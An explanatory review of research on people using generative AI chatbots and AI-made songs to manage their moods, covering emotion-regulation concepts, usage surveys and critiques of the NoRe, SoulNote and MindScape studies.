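# Using generative AI to manage one's own emotions: benefits and risks for wellbeing

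## Managing mood with AI-generated content: basic ideas and how common it is

People have long used music, diaries and conversation to manage how they feel. Generative AI, software that produces new text, music or images in response to a written request, gives them another way to do it. For example, a woman's manager criticises her in front of the team. She says nothing and is still angry on the bus home. When she gets home, she types a few lines about her day and asks an AI system for a song about it. About a minute later, she has a song that mentions her manager.

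The request "Write me a song about my day" doesn't make clear what she wants from the song. She may want to keep the feeling and stay angry for a while, with music that fits. She may want to soften it so that she can eat dinner and sleep. Or she may want to strengthen it, turning partly suppressed irritation into enough anger to complain tomorrow. A song that serves one of these aims can defeat another.

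### Regulating an emotion

Psychologists use *emotion regulation* to mean a person's attempts to change which emotions they have, how strong those emotions are or how long they last. This includes trying to feel worse as well as better, and it applies to good moods as well as bad ones.

People regulate their emotions with a handful of common strategies, and the woman with the song could be using almost any of them. *Distraction* means moving attention to something else, as she would by asking for a silly song about her cat instead. *Reappraisal* means changing an emotion by interpreting the situation differently, as she might if a verse suggested that the manager was frightened of losing the contract. *Expression* means putting the feeling into words, sound or gesture, which she did when she typed her lines, before the song existed. *Rumination* means dwelling repeatedly and passively on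 negative feelings and their causes, as she would if she played the angry chorus eleven times while rehearsing what she should have said. *Savouring* means deliberately attending to a good experience to prolong or strengthen the pleasure in it.

Expression and rumination are hard for an observer to tell apart, because in both a person attends closely to something painful, and the same song can accompany either. The difference is whether the person's thinking makes progress. There is also no reliable guide to which music suits which strategy. *Music for mood regulation*, a University of Cambridge research project, starts from the observation that many people use music to manage their moods, but researchers know little about how strategies, musical features and individual differences combine.

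Researchers often describe feelings, and changes in them, using two axes. *Valence* is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is, and *arousal* is how activated or calm it is. Anger is unpleasant and high in arousal, sadness is unpleasant and low in arousal, and contentment is pleasant and low in arousal. Moving from anger to contentment therefore requires a change on both axes, and slow, quiet music that lowers arousal provides part of that change. A sad person is already low in arousal, so the same music may not change how they feel. This model is crude because fear and anger are nearly the same on both axes, yet a frightened person and an angry one usually need different things.

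### From a prompt to a song or a reply

A chatbot's reply comes from a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. Given the lines about the manager, the model computes a probability for each possible next fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers also train the model on human judgements of which replies are better, which is largely why the answer reads as a sympathetic response and not as a continuation of her diary. To make a song, a language model typically first turns the request into lyrics and a short description of a style, such as a slow piano ballad. A second model, trained on recordings and descriptions of them, then produces the sound. Some music models generate compressed snippets of audio one after another, much as a language model generates words. Others start with random noise and remove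 it in stages until the result fits the description. Both methods involve chance, so the same diary entry yields a different song each time.

A playlist can also match a mood, and software has been choosing playlists for years, but a streaming service selects from recordings that musicians made for a general audience. The woman can find an angry song there, but not one about Tuesday's meeting. She will also eventually run out of good matches, whereas a generator can keep producing songs for as long as she asks.

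The largest difference is probably that the content starts from the user's own words. If someone types that she always lets people walk over her, that sentence may well become the chorus of a song. Hearing it sung might give her some distance from the thought, or it might reinforce it. Researchers have built systems that use this kind of material, including NoRe, which turns journal entries into songs. The software has only the text, so the song will also leave out whatever she omitted about the day, including her own part in it.

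### Mood in the next minutes and wellbeing over months

*Mood* here means how a person feels over a few minutes or hours. *Wellbeing* is how their life goes over weeks or longer, including their mood, satisfaction, functioning and relationships. The two usually rise and fall together, but one can improve without the other.

Suppose the woman rates her mood at 3 out of 10 when she gets home, and a song raises it to 5. She used to phone her sister on evenings like this, but that took longer and only raised it to 4, so she switches to songs. Three months later, each song still lifts her mood by two points, but she and her sister hardly speak. Because she has never raised the problem with her manager, she now has four bad evenings a week instead of one. Her life has got worse even though the songs improve her mood every time. A difficult conversation with her manager could do the reverse, ruining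 one evening but improving the rest of the year.

This case is invented, so it is not evidence that AI songs replace contact with a sister. It does show why a mood rating taken just after a song is not enough to tell whether the habit is good for someone. It also shows why people might worry about emotional dependence, which means relying on a tool for emotional relief in a way that is hard to cut back or that displaces other ways of coping.

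### What a study can show

Much of the disagreement about AI and wellbeing is about what each type of study can establish. The weakest test of an effect is the *single-arm study*, in which everyone gets the intervention. People use a mood tool when they feel unusually low, and such moods tend to lift on their own. Suppose a group's mood is normally around 6, people open the app at 3, and an hour later they would have been at 5 with or without it. A single-arm study would show a two-point gain, even though the app caused none of it. Some of a measured gain may also be an *expectancy effect*, improvement that comes from believing an intervention will work.

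In a *randomised trial*, chance decides who gets the intervention and who gets something else, so the groups are alike on average and natural recovery happens in both. If mood rises by 2.5 points with the song and by 2 without it, the song accounts for half a point. How much such a result means depends on what the comparison group gets. *Efficacy of a conversational AI agent for psychiatric symptoms* describes a trial in Israel in which researchers assigned distressed university students to 12 weeks with an AI conversation platform, to face-to-face group therapy or to a waiting list, and followed them for another three months. The waiting list controls for natural recovery but does little to control for expectancy, because people on it know they are getting nothing. Group therapy is the more demanding comparison, since its participants also expect to improve. The follow-up brings the trial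 closer to measuring wellbeing in the sense used here.

A *survey* can show how many people do something, who they are and what they think of it, but not how it affects them. If distressed people use chatbots more, the distress may have led them to use chatbots, the chatbots may have added to the distress, or something else, such as losing a job, may have caused both.

### How many people do it

Published estimates of how many people use AI-generated content to manage their mood range from about 3% to nearly everyone. Most of this range comes from differences in whom researchers asked and how they worded the question.

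In a widely reported survey from November 2025, psychologists at Tel-Hai University in Israel questioned 584 adults aged 18 to 70 through an online panel. All had used ChatGPT, Gemini or a similar system in the past year. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Каждый третий пользователь обращается к ИИ за психологической помощью* (2026), a Russian-language news report on the study, 29.3% had at least once asked an AI for emotional support, advice on coping or help with their mental health. Among people in severe distress, the share was 47%. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026), which reported the result to American psychiatrists, rounded the figure up in its headline. That "third of users" includes people who tried it only once.

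The preprint *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support* reports that distress was the main predictor of using AI for support. People with an anxious attachment style, who worry about whether others will be there for them, also used it more, but their higher distress accounted for most of the difference. People who avoid closeness with others used it less, even at the same level of distress. This is some evidence against the idea that chatbots mainly attract people who dislike depending on others.

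In *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents*, Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues (2026) found that only 662 of 24,132 students at English schools (2.7%) had used an AI platform for mental health support in the past year. The students, whose average age was 14, were mostly in Oxfordshire and Liverpool and answered between February and May 2025. McBain and colleagues found a much higher rate, 13.1%, among Americans aged 12 to 21 in almost the same months, and their figure had risen to 19.2% by November 2025.

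Age explains some of the gap between England and the United States, but the wording of the questions probably explains more. The English students saw AI in a list of possible sources of mental health support, alongside information websites and specialist services. Okechukwu and colleagues think this made their estimate conservative, since most other researchers ask what people use AI for and include mental health as one of the answers. The American question also covered help when feeling sad, angry or nervous. A 14-year-old who complains to ChatGPT about a friend could easily say yes to the American question but no to having sought "mental health support". The American wording is therefore a better measure of how people use AI to manage everyday moods.

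Broader categories again produce higher numbers. Newsday reported a poll by Elon University and The Washington Post in which 27% of Americans took personal, emotional or social queries to chatbots, but the category included entertainment and romantic chats. In Britain, the government's AI Security Institute found that one in three people used AI for emotional support, companionship or social interaction. eWeek reported that figure under the headline *33% of UK Citizens Now Use AI for Therapy*, which the figure does not support. The same article includes the more useful findings that nearly 10% talk to AI systems for emotional purposes every week and 4% do so daily.

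Estimates also depend on who is counted. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), based on a February 2026 survey, found that 10% of all US adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Because Pew's percentages include people who never use chatbots, the 10% figure understates how common emotional support is among users, which should be considered when comparing it with the Israeli figure, about three times as high. At least 42% of US adults use chatbots, since that many use them to search for information, so the share of users who seek emotional support or advice could be as high as 24%. Use for emotional support also varies greatly with age. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) puts the rate for adults under 30 at twice the national average.

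*Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support* (Bodner, Lim and colleagues, 2026) combines the available surveys and estimates that about 27% of AI users use it for this purpose. The match with the Elon poll is a coincidence, as that poll's 27% refers to Americans in general. The estimate is rough because it mixes surveys of AI users with surveys of whole populations, and in one case parents answered for their children. The low end of the quoted range, 3%, seems to come from an analysis by the AI company Anthropic, which classed 2.9% of 4.5 million conversations with its Claude chatbot as emotional. The share of users who had at least one such conversation could be much higher.

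Bodner and colleagues found that average reported use was 19% in the five polls that verified who was answering, and 35.8% in the fourteen that did not, or did not say. They cite research suggesting that bots may produce 30 to 50% of responses in unverified online surveys. The two groups of polls also differ in other ways, so bots may not explain the whole gap, but the risk of fake responses is a good reason to trust the lower numbers more. One of the verified polls, by the health research organisation KFF in early 2026, found that 16% of US adults use AI for mental health or emotional wellbeing. A sensible estimate for American adults in early 2026 is between Pew's 10% and KFF's 16%, with a clearly higher share among the young.

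All of these surveys cover chatbots or AI platforms in general. None gives a separate figure for people who generate songs to manage a mood, and the chatbot percentages are not a valid estimate of it. Pew's list of uses includes creating or editing images and videos, at 24%, but has no item for music.

### Whether people think it helps

Americans are more pessimistic than optimistic about emotional support from chatbots. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports on a Pew survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026. For loneliness, 39% thought chatbots mostly hurt the people who use them, while 19% thought they mostly help. The figures were 36% and 17% for depression, and 29% and 22% for stress. On each question, roughly three in ten were unsure and between 14% and 18% expected no difference.

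Opinion is much more evenly divided on stress, the closest of the three to an ordinary bad day. Among adults under 30, the split is nearly even, at 32% to 30%. The same age group is the most pessimistic about loneliness, with 49% saying that chatbots do more to hurt, although it uses chatbots for emotional support the most. These young adults may have learned this from experience, or they may be thinking of other people's use rather than their own. Most respondents of any age had not tried the practice they were judging.

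People who have tried it give better reports. In the Elon poll, half of those who took personal matters to a chatbot said it made them feel better when stressed or upset, according to a Korean news article on the results, *"사람보다 네가 더 좋아"…AI에게 속마음 털어놓는 시대* (김, 2026). About nine in ten of McBain and colleagues' young American users called the advice somewhat or very helpful. Of the English students who rated the support, 55.9% found it helpful, 31.4% neither helpful nor unhelpful and 12.8% unhelpful. These last two results may be closer than they look, because the English students had a neutral option, and lukewarm users without one will often choose "somewhat helpful".

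Bodner and colleagues include a British survey of 2,000 people in which 37% used AI for their mental health, and 11% of those users said they felt more anxious or depressed afterwards. Among the English students, 63.2% of users wanted more support than they had received, even though 92.1% had also gone to another source, such as family, school or a health service. These users were already lonelier and more depressed than their classmates, so their wish for more support is not evidence that the chatbot didn't help. A rating of "helpful" is equally weak evidence that their lives improved.

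## Songs made from journal entries: the NoRe study

*NoRe* (Park, Cho and colleagues, 2025) describes a web application of the same name, short for "Note & Rest", that turns diary entries into songs. Users write an entry and choose whether the music should keep, strengthen or tone down the emotion in it, and two AI models then produce the song. With most music generators, users have to work out for themselves what a song about their day is for. The researchers, from Seoul National University and KAIST in South Korea, tested the application with 15 students for a week. The study was too small and too short to show whether such songs improve people's lives, but it does show what the students chose on good days and bad ones.

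### From diary entry to song

Suppose the woman whose manager criticised her in front of the team keeps her diary in NoRe. She types, "My manager went through my slides in front of everyone and I just nodded. I always let people walk over me." Two settings below the text let her turn lyrics on or off and choose whether the music should maintain, amplify or moderate the emotion in the entry. She wants to sleep tonight, so she picks "moderate" and leaves the lyrics off.

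She clicks a button, and GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, turns the entry into a short description of a song, such as "slow indie folk, tense at first, warm guitar, gradually settling". (Her entry and this description are invented, but the steps are the ones NoRe uses.) She can edit the description before pasting it into Suno, a commercial music generator, which produces two songs. If she likes neither, she can change the description and try again. She then copies the link to her favourite into NoRe, rates the song from 1 to 7 and saves it with the entry. A dot on a calendar marks the day, and clicking it opens the text and the song.

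She has to do the copying herself because other software could not access Suno directly at the time, so Park and colleagues gave every participant a Suno account. Her diary text goes to one outside company and a description based on it goes to another, which raises questions about privacy. Suno works only from the description, so the song will not mention the slides if GPT-4o leaves them out. At the time of the study, the description also had to be under 200 characters, less than twice the length of her two sentences.

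### Four ways of describing a song

Before building NoRe, Park and colleagues ran a formative study to guide its design. They recruited 15 people in their twenties who kept diaries, 12 of them women. Each provided two entries, one about pleasant emotions and one about unpleasant ones. GPT-4o was given four prompts to write song descriptions for each entry, and Suno turned the descriptions into instrumental pieces. The participants rated how well each piece reflected what they had written on a scale from 1 to 7.

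The strictest prompt made GPT-4o identify the main emotion in the entry and then apply rules from a 2007 MIT thesis by Owen Meyers. The rules give depression a minor key, complex harmony, a slow tempo, an irregular rhythm and low volume, and relaxation a major key, simple harmony and an even slower tempo. A looser prompt combined the rules with some of the story in the entry. Another left out the rules and had GPT-4o condense the entry into one short sentence that began with a genre. The loosest prompt required only that GPT-4o name a genre.

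Pieces from the free prompt scored 4.37 on average and pieces from the rule-bound prompt 3.83, the lowest of the four. Park and colleagues concluded that NoRe should leave GPT-4o free to interpret the entry. This was a sensible design decision, since the free prompt was also the simplest, but the scores are weak evidence that it works better. The gap of about half a point could easily be chance, because there were only 30 pieces per prompt and individual ratings typically lay almost two points from the average. Park and colleagues give no test result for this comparison.

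The mood of the entry made a bigger difference than the prompt. Pieces from pleasant entries scored 4.59 and pieces from unpleasant entries 3.63, which is below the midpoint of the scale. One diarist explained that music for unpleasant emotions has to get "even the subtle details" right to feel accurate. This is plausible, because a cheerful tune suits most good days reasonably well, but guilt about a friend and dread of an exam need very different music. The poorer match for unpleasant entries is a problem for anyone who hopes to use such songs for comfort, since those are the entries where comfort would matter most.

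The interviews revealed a second difficulty. The diarists said they were more satisfied when a piece captured their entry, and one valued this above her own taste in music. But most also wanted to end up calm and content, which on a bad day means hearing music that doesn't match the entry. The same woman said she would want music with the opposite emotion when trying to moderate a feeling. Park and colleagues therefore let users choose "maintain", "amplify" or "moderate" for each entry. They kept the writing of the description automatic because none of the diarists wanted to do it from scratch.

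### A week of diary songs

For the main study, Park and colleagues recruited 15 Korean-speaking students aged 19 to 29, 13 of them women. Six had taken part in the formative study, so they had already shown an interest in the idea. The researchers asked everyone to use NoRe on at least three of seven days and paid them about 35 dollars regardless of how often they used it. The students wrote 50 entries, an average of 3.33 each. That is little more than the researchers had asked for, which suggests that the students found NoRe easy enough to use, but not that they were especially keen to use it.

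After each session, the students rated their agreement with a set of statements, again from 1 to 7. The average was 6.08 for reminiscence (remembering the day), 5.56 for emotion regulation and 5.36 for self-understanding. The songs averaged 5.50 for reflecting the entry and 5.52 for satisfaction.

The highest of these scores, for reminiscence, may be the least informative. The statement was "Today's use of the NoRe helped me remember the day's events", and writing down what happened helps people remember it with or without a song. The statements about emotion regulation and self-understanding have the same weakness, because they were also about using NoRe, which includes keeping a diary. Earlier studies that Park and colleagues cite found that diary writing on its own can reduce stress and symptoms of depression, and the diarists in the formative study already believed that writing helped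 them manage their emotions. Students who wrote for a week without hearing any music might therefore have given scores of 5 or 6 as well.

A control group of such students would have answered this, but the study had only one group. It is also unclear whether the students wrote more than usual during the study. All of them reported writing at least twice a week in the month before, yet the paper's appendix lists eight of the 15 as typically writing about once a month. For those eight, writing three entries in a week may itself have been a change. Researchers can test the parts of such a system separately. *From Daily Song to Daily Self* (2026), on a later journaling tool, includes a condition with AI-generated music but no dialogue or lyrics.

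Park and colleagues did not measure mood before and after a session either. They asked the students whether NoRe had helped. Mood ratings before writing, after writing and after the song would have shown any drop during the writing and recovery during the music, which a single statement about regulation cannot show. Students with opposite results could also give that statement the same score. A student who had turned a good mood into elation and one who had calmed down after an argument could both give it a 6. A student whom the song had upset and one whom it had not affected could both give it a 1.

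The satisfaction scores also call for caution, because students rated only the song they chose to keep from at least two. In the 15 of 50 cases where they had first changed the description, median satisfaction was 7, compared with 6 for the rest. Park and colleagues see this as a reason to give users simple ways to adjust the music. One student, for example, found the first version too fast to be relaxing and got a slower one that suited her. However, people tend to stop revising a song when they like it, which partly accounts for the high scores of revised songs.

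### What people chose on good and bad days

The application's logs are more useful than the ratings because they show what the students actually did. In interviews after the week, the students told the researchers which emotions had dominated each entry. The table compares these emotions with the choices recorded in the logs.

| Mood of the entry | Entries | Maintain | Amplify | Moderate | Song with lyrics |
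|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | 17 | 6 | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| Unpleasant | 11 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Mixed | 13 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Neutral | 9 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| All | 50 | 30 | 11 | 9 | 20 |

Students amplified 9 of the 17 pleasant entries and only two others. Amplifying pleasant feelings is a form of savouring, and whether it works is a question for experiments. Of the 11 unpleasant entries, students moderated only 4, maintained 6 and amplified 1. This is more surprising, because comments from diarists in the formative study suggested that "moderate" would be the usual choice on a bad day. One student told the interviewers that she had maintained the good feelings in her entries and would probably have moderated bad ones. Judging by the logs, such predictions do not seem very reliable, although 11 entries is a small sample.

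The use of lyrics also varied with the mood of the entry. Of the songs for pleasant entries, 11 of 17 had lyrics, while 8 of the 11 songs for unpleasant entries and 11 of the 13 for mixed entries were instrumental. One student said the lyrics reflected her negative feelings too directly. She preferred an instrumental so she could avoid focusing on particular parts and "just let it pass by".

On bad days, then, these students mostly turned off the lyrics about their own lives, which no playlist could have given them. That left an instrumental in a suitable genre, tempo and mood, which is much closer to what a streaming service already offers. One student, however, said that in a bad mood she has trouble finding an existing song that fits, and that the generated one came closer. Another felt more strongly that a song was "me" and "mine" because it came from her own writing. Knowing where an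 instrumental came from might therefore matter even when nothing in the sound reveals it. To test this, researchers could play people a piece made from a stranger's diary and tell them it was made from their own.

The counts are less reliable than they look in a table. Park and colleagues used a chi-squared test, which compares the observed counts with those expected if mood and choice were unrelated, and found that mood was significantly associated with both the strategy and the lyrics. McHugh's guide to the test includes two relevant requirements: each person may contribute to only one cell of the table, and at least 80% of the cells should have an expected count of 5 or more.

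The NoRe data meet neither requirement. Fifteen people supplied 50 entries, so a student who picked "maintain" out of habit could add several entries to the same column, and the test would treat them as coming from different people. In the table of strategies, 8 of the 12 expected counts are below 5. The lyrics table comes closer, with 2 of 8 below 5. McHugh warns that a test under such conditions may give the right answer or a false positive.

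The pattern for pleasant entries probably holds despite these objections. If mood made no difference, we would expect students to amplify about 4 of the 17 pleasant entries and moderate 2 of the unpleasant ones. They amplified 9 and moderated 4. The evidence that people tone down bad feelings more than other feelings is therefore only two extra entries, which could both have come from one person.

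The mood labels also have a weakness, because students supplied them at the end of the week, after hearing the songs. If a warm song made a bad day seem less bad, the student may have remembered the entry as mixed, and it would be missing from the unpleasant row.

### Comforting, artificial or larger than life

In the interviews, several students described the songs as more than a pleasant extra. One said that she tended to recall negative emotions and ruminate on them while writing, and that listening to the song afterwards felt like returning to reality and calmed her down. Her account is the study's best testimony that a song can interrupt rumination. But she needed to recover from the writing, which is also part of NoRe. If the writing upsets her and the song calms her down, she may feel no better afterwards than she did before she started. Other music, or simply closing the diary, might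 also have calmed her.

Another student enjoyed songs that matched her emotions because they made her feel that "someone was empathizing" with her. A third felt relieved to hear comforting words about the worries she had written down. Lyrics can therefore help on a bad day, even though most students avoided them. A comforting lyric may offer a new way of seeing the problem (reappraisal) as well as sympathy.

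A few students had trouble connecting with the music because no human had meant anything by it. One of them, the student who had found lyrics about her negative feelings too direct, said that it "felt artificial", but she also said that it had made her notice things she had missed while writing.

Some complaints about the songs may soon be out of date. Several students didn't know the musical terms they needed to change a description, and one wanted to adjust the music by conversation, as with ChatGPT. Suno has since released version 5.5 of its generator, according to its *What's New*, and *Lyrics improvements on Web* (2026) announced that users can now edit lyrics through ordinary requests, such as making a line funnier. Better tools could narrow the gap between the songs for good and bad days. They would help less if a listener minds that nobody wrote the song, and a more accurate sad song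 might comfort some people and keep others sad for longer.

In the oddest case, a student wrote about a "quiet hope" that everyone could live well and rated its strength at about 1. The song with lyrics made the feeling "full of hope" and more dramatic, which she really liked. Nothing suggests that this harmed her, but it shows that a generated song can change the strength of a feeling while appearing only to express it. Songs with verses and a chorus may be prone to this because it is hard to write one about a very mild hope. NoRe also stores the song next to the entry, so if she comes back in a year and plays the song first, she may remember a more hopeful day than the one she had.

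All of these students were talking to the team that had built the application, and most people are polite in that situation. Their accounts are good evidence that such reactions occur, but not of how common they are or how long they last.

### What "maintain" means on a sad day

People mostly regulate their emotions to feel better and rarely to feel worse, as Tuck, Taillon and Thompson note in *Prohedonic Emotion Regulation Goals in Everyday Life* (2026). Why, then, did students choose to maintain the emotion in 6 of their 11 unpleasant entries?

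They may have been practising acceptance, which means letting a feeling exist without fighting it. The woman with the critical manager might choose an angry song because she is angry and sees no reason to pretend otherwise, and her anger might pass after she listens to it. According to *Lay Theories About Whether Emotion Helps or Hinders*, people who see emotions as generally useful tend to accept their own reactions more, feel less distressed by them, and have greater wellbeing over time. Some people also put up with a bad feeling to achieve something else, such as understanding what went wrong. *Emotion Differentiation in Adolescents* describes adolescents as more willing than older adults to do this when it serves a long-term goal, and the NoRe students were not much older than adolescents.

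Listeners who chose "maintain" may instead have been ruminating, which is just as easy with the same setting and the same song. *Dispositional Mindfulness and Psychological Health*, a review of 93 papers, treats rumination as a risk factor for distress and depression. According to the review, mindful people are no less aware of their thoughts than others, but they are less attached to them and judge them less. A click on "maintain" does not record whether a listener relates to their thoughts in this way.

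Many of the "maintain" choices may have been about the music rather than the emotion. Students also chose "maintain" for 8 of the 9 neutral entries, which had no strong emotion to maintain. One student picked it to hear the "baseline" before trying the other options. Another liked that her "maintain" song did not seem to be trying to amplify or suppress anything. The caption to the paper's picture of the interface calls the option "Reflect". Some students, then, probably took the button to mean "make the music match what I wrote", which they could ask for without deciding anything about the feeling.

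Even if every student had meant acceptance, it might not have helped them. *The consequences of effortful emotion regulation when processing distressing material* compared acceptance with suppression, or holding emotions down. A week later, acceptance was associated with more negative feeling and a stronger bodily response to emotional images, while suppression was associated with a weaker response to everything, including pleasant material. Which is preferable depends on what the person needs that week.

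To tell acceptance from dwelling, researchers would have to ask people what they were thinking about during the song and how they felt an hour later and the next morning. Such studies are feasible, since researchers for *Emotion Regulation in Everyday Life* asked people about their goals and strategies in negative situations five times a day. The logs that Park and colleagues list contain the entries, descriptions, settings and links to the songs, but not how often anyone played a song. Park and colleagues also report a single average for emotion regulation across all 50 entries, so a reader can't check whether students felt more helped when they moderated a bad feeling than when they maintained it. Experiments on sad music and rumination provide more evidence about whether acceptance or dwelling is likely, and for whom.

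### The researchers' own warning

Park and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not allow causal conclusions and that a week may be too short to judge lasting effects. The short duration is also a problem for the positive results, because 12 of the 15 students had never made music with AI before, and making songs about their own lives would probably become less exciting with repetition.

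They also warn that sustained self-reflection, especially without human oversight, can worsen distress and pessimism or lead to too much introspection. They consider the risk greater for vulnerable people and in clinical use, and recommend clear disclaimers, a procedure for getting users more help when they need it, and links to human support. NoRe invites people to write about a bad day, hear it again as music and return to both later, so the warning applies to its central function.

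The warning comes from earlier research on reflection. Park and colleagues describe no student who got worse during the study, but that is only mildly reassuring. Even if songs like these harmed one user in ten, there would be about a 20% chance that nobody in a group of 15 was harmed. The students were also regular diarists who had volunteered for a study about diaries, and people who already find it helpful to write about their feelings are probably among the least likely to get stuck dwelling on them.

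## AI-assisted journals used for weeks: SoulNote, MindScape and Resonance

The NoRe students made songs for only a week, so some of their enthusiasm may have been for the novelty, which would wear off with longer use. Longer use might also help, because a person who keeps returning to the same problem may start to see it differently, and the software would have more entries about that person's life to draw on.

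The review *Scoping the Landscape of Large Language Model-based Affective Personal Informatics* (2026) cites several AI-assisted journals, some combined with art or games. People used three such systems, SoulNote, MindScape and Resonance, for two to eight weeks. The AI helped users write songs in SoulNote, wrote the questions they answered in MindScape, and suggested things to do in Resonance.

### SoulNote: writing a song in conversation

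SoulNote, described in *From Daily Song to Daily Self*, is a Korean web application for deaf and hard-of-hearing people. Its users have some hearing through implants or hearing aids and are comfortable communicating in writing, but many have little experience of describing music or talking about their feelings. Four music therapists helped design it. They expected these users to find technical questions about music hard to answer, so SoulNote's questions are about scenes and memories instead.

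Suppose the woman whose manager criticised her is hard of hearing and uses SoulNote that evening. A chatbot running on GPT-4.1 asks about her day and proposes a theme for a song. It asks what scene comes to mind, and she describes her colleagues staring at the table while the manager went through her slides. The chatbot drafts lyrics from this, and she can rewrite them herself or ask for changes to a particular line. She and the chatbot then choose the mood, tempo, instruments and voice, and a commercial music generator produces the song. SoulNote plays it with moving shapes and text that show the rhythm, pitch and lyrics. Finally, the chatbot asks how the song made her feel, and SoulNote stores the song with a summary of the conversation.

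Twelve people aged 26 to 67 used SoulNote for three weeks and were paid about 200 dollars. All of them completed the 12 requested sessions. Sessions averaged 41 minutes, so participants spent an average of more than eight hours writing songs. The researchers analysed the conversations, weekly reports and interviews, and used earlier theories of emotional development to group their findings into three kinds of change.

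The first was self-insight. Half the participants kept returning to the same subject, such as learning to hear with an implant or looking for a job. Nine said seeing their situation as lyrics helped them look at it more objectively. One woman had felt under pressure to recover quickly after surgery and gradually came to think it was fine to go slower, a clear case of reappraisal. Seven particularly liked lyrics that stayed close to their own words and did not dramatise them. The NoRe student whose quiet hope became a dramatic song had the opposite experience.

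Participants also described changes in how they regulated their emotions. A woman who had always chosen calm music when stressed took the chatbot's suggestion of a bright, faster song and was surprised that it worked. Another found that strong beats helped her. Five participants facing a long rehabilitation or a job search returned to their songs, playing each about three times on average, and said this helped them keep going.

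The third kind of change was in everyday attitudes to emotion and self-care, and it is the most interesting because it happened outside the application. Six participants said they had become more open with family, friends or colleagues. One got back in touch with her younger sister after writing about their good memories. Another used to go home without a word when she was treated unfairly at work, but after writing lyrics addressed to her colleagues, she began to speak up when there were misunderstandings. In these two cases, writing songs seems to have led people back to conversations they were avoiding, whereas the usual worry is that such tools replace those conversations.

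All of these findings come from what participants told the researchers. The study had no control group and no standard measure of wellbeing before and after. The researchers say their findings describe how people used SoulNote and do not show that it works better than other kinds of journaling. Twelve conversations about one's life with a patient human interviewer might have had similar effects.

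Four participants wanted the chatbot to explore their circumstances in more depth, but it kept steering the conversation towards lyrics. One participant could predict its questions after about six sessions and sometimes felt bored. Another wanted to talk about whatever was on her mind, even if it didn't fit the song. Three did not change the lyrics because they were afraid of spoiling the song's structure. The researchers had screened applicants for signs of serious depression, and one researcher monitored the conversations throughout. They recorded no adverse events.

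### Making a song and receiving one

SoulNote users do much more of the work than NoRe users, who write an entry, click a button and get a song. The researchers ran a second, smaller study that helps to show whether the extra work matters. Ten new participants tried four ways of journaling within a week, in varying order. They wrote a diary entry and lyrics without help, developed lyrics with the chatbot but heard no music, generated music from a short prompt, and used the whole of SoulNote. They rated each session afterwards on scales from 1 to 7.

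Generated music alone scored 6.13 for emotional change, about as high as the full system, but only 4.30 for self-expression, and participants had trouble writing prompts that captured their mood. The conversation alone scored 6.30 for self-awareness, also about as high as the full system. If these ratings are right, receiving a song is enough to make people feel better for a while, and the work of making one mainly helps them understand what they feel.

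Writing without help scored 4.56 for self-awareness but 3.40 for emotional change. This is not a fair test of an ordinary diary, because participants also had to turn their day into lyrics and half of them did not finish. People who could not finish their lyrics are unlikely to report feeling much better. The study also had only ten people, who rated each method after a single session, so it cannot show whether greater self-awareness has any later benefit.

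People may need practice as well as effort before an AI helps them reflect. In *Musical Mirrors* (2026), a songwriter describes writing 16 pieces with a language model between July 2025 and March 2026. The model deepened the writer's contact with the material, but only after a long period of learning how to use it. The writer contrasts this with earlier research on AI-assisted tarot reading, in which instant answers tended to bypass people's own intuition. This is one person's account of their own work.

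Writing the lyrics themselves might also explain why SoulNote's users valued lyrics about their troubles, while NoRe's students mostly turned lyrics off on bad days, because a painful line is easier to hear if you chose it. A simpler explanation is that people who hear less of the music rely more on the words and visuals. To separate the effect of writing a song from the effect of hearing it, researchers could play the same finished song to the person who wrote it and to someone else with a similar problem.

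### MindScape: questions based on phone data

Many people who would like to keep a journal don't know what to write. In *MindScape Study*, Nepal, Pillai and colleagues (2024) tried to solve this with an Android app that bases its journaling questions on phone data. MindScape records things like walking, sleep, calls, texts, time spent in apps, the length of conversations and visits to places on campus. It compares these with the user's average over the past 30 days, and GPT-4 writes a question about what has changed.

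MindScape also gives GPT-4 the user's ranking of four topics (social life, sleep, fitness and digital habits), the week of term and the mood the user has just reported. If the mood is low, MindScape instructs GPT-4 to invite gratitude or self-compassion. It therefore tries to change a bad mood, whereas NoRe lets the user decide whether to keep it.

MindScape sends a notification two hours before bedtime. The student says how the day went, does a one-minute breathing exercise, sees the question and types or records an answer. Four times a day, the app also sends a short remark about what the student seems to have been doing, which the student answers with a thumbs up or down.

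A phone can record what people did, but not what it meant to them. If the woman with the critical manager used MindScape, it might ask why she had talked to fewer people than usual that day, and she could answer by writing about the meeting. It could just as easily ask about her step count. Students in the study complained about repeated questions, questions about being in a dormitory when they were somewhere else, and a question based on a burst of spam calls that MindScape had counted as a busy social day.

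Twenty students at Dartmouth College in the United States used the app. The researchers had excluded applicants with high depression scores. The students received personalised questions for six weeks and then the same open question, "What's on your mind today?", for two more. They filled in a long set of questionnaires at the start and after the sixth week, and short surveys every week.

After six weeks, scores for pleasant moods rose by about 7% and those for unpleasant moods fell by about 11%. Loneliness fell 6%, and mindfulness and self-reflection rose by about as much. In the weekly surveys, scores on a short anxiety and depression questionnaire, scored from 0 to 12, fell by about a quarter of a point a week. But the same surveys showed no significant change in pleasant or unpleasant mood, so the evidence on mood is mixed.

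The results for overall wellbeing were mixed. Emotion regulation did not change significantly, which is surprising for a tool of this kind, and life satisfaction hardly changed. Scores for "positive relations with others", meaning warm and trusting relationships, fell by a statistically significant 13%, a larger percentage change than any of the improvements.

Chance could explain why relationships seemed worse when loneliness improved, because Nepal and colleagues compared more than 20 scores from 20 people and counted some results as significant at a looser threshold than the usual 5%. The questions may also have made students notice how little they saw their friends. About 42% of the personalised questions were about social life, and one student said that they were a reminder of not having socialised much in person, which had led to contacting friends more often. A student in that position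 might rate their relationships lower because they had started to care about them more.

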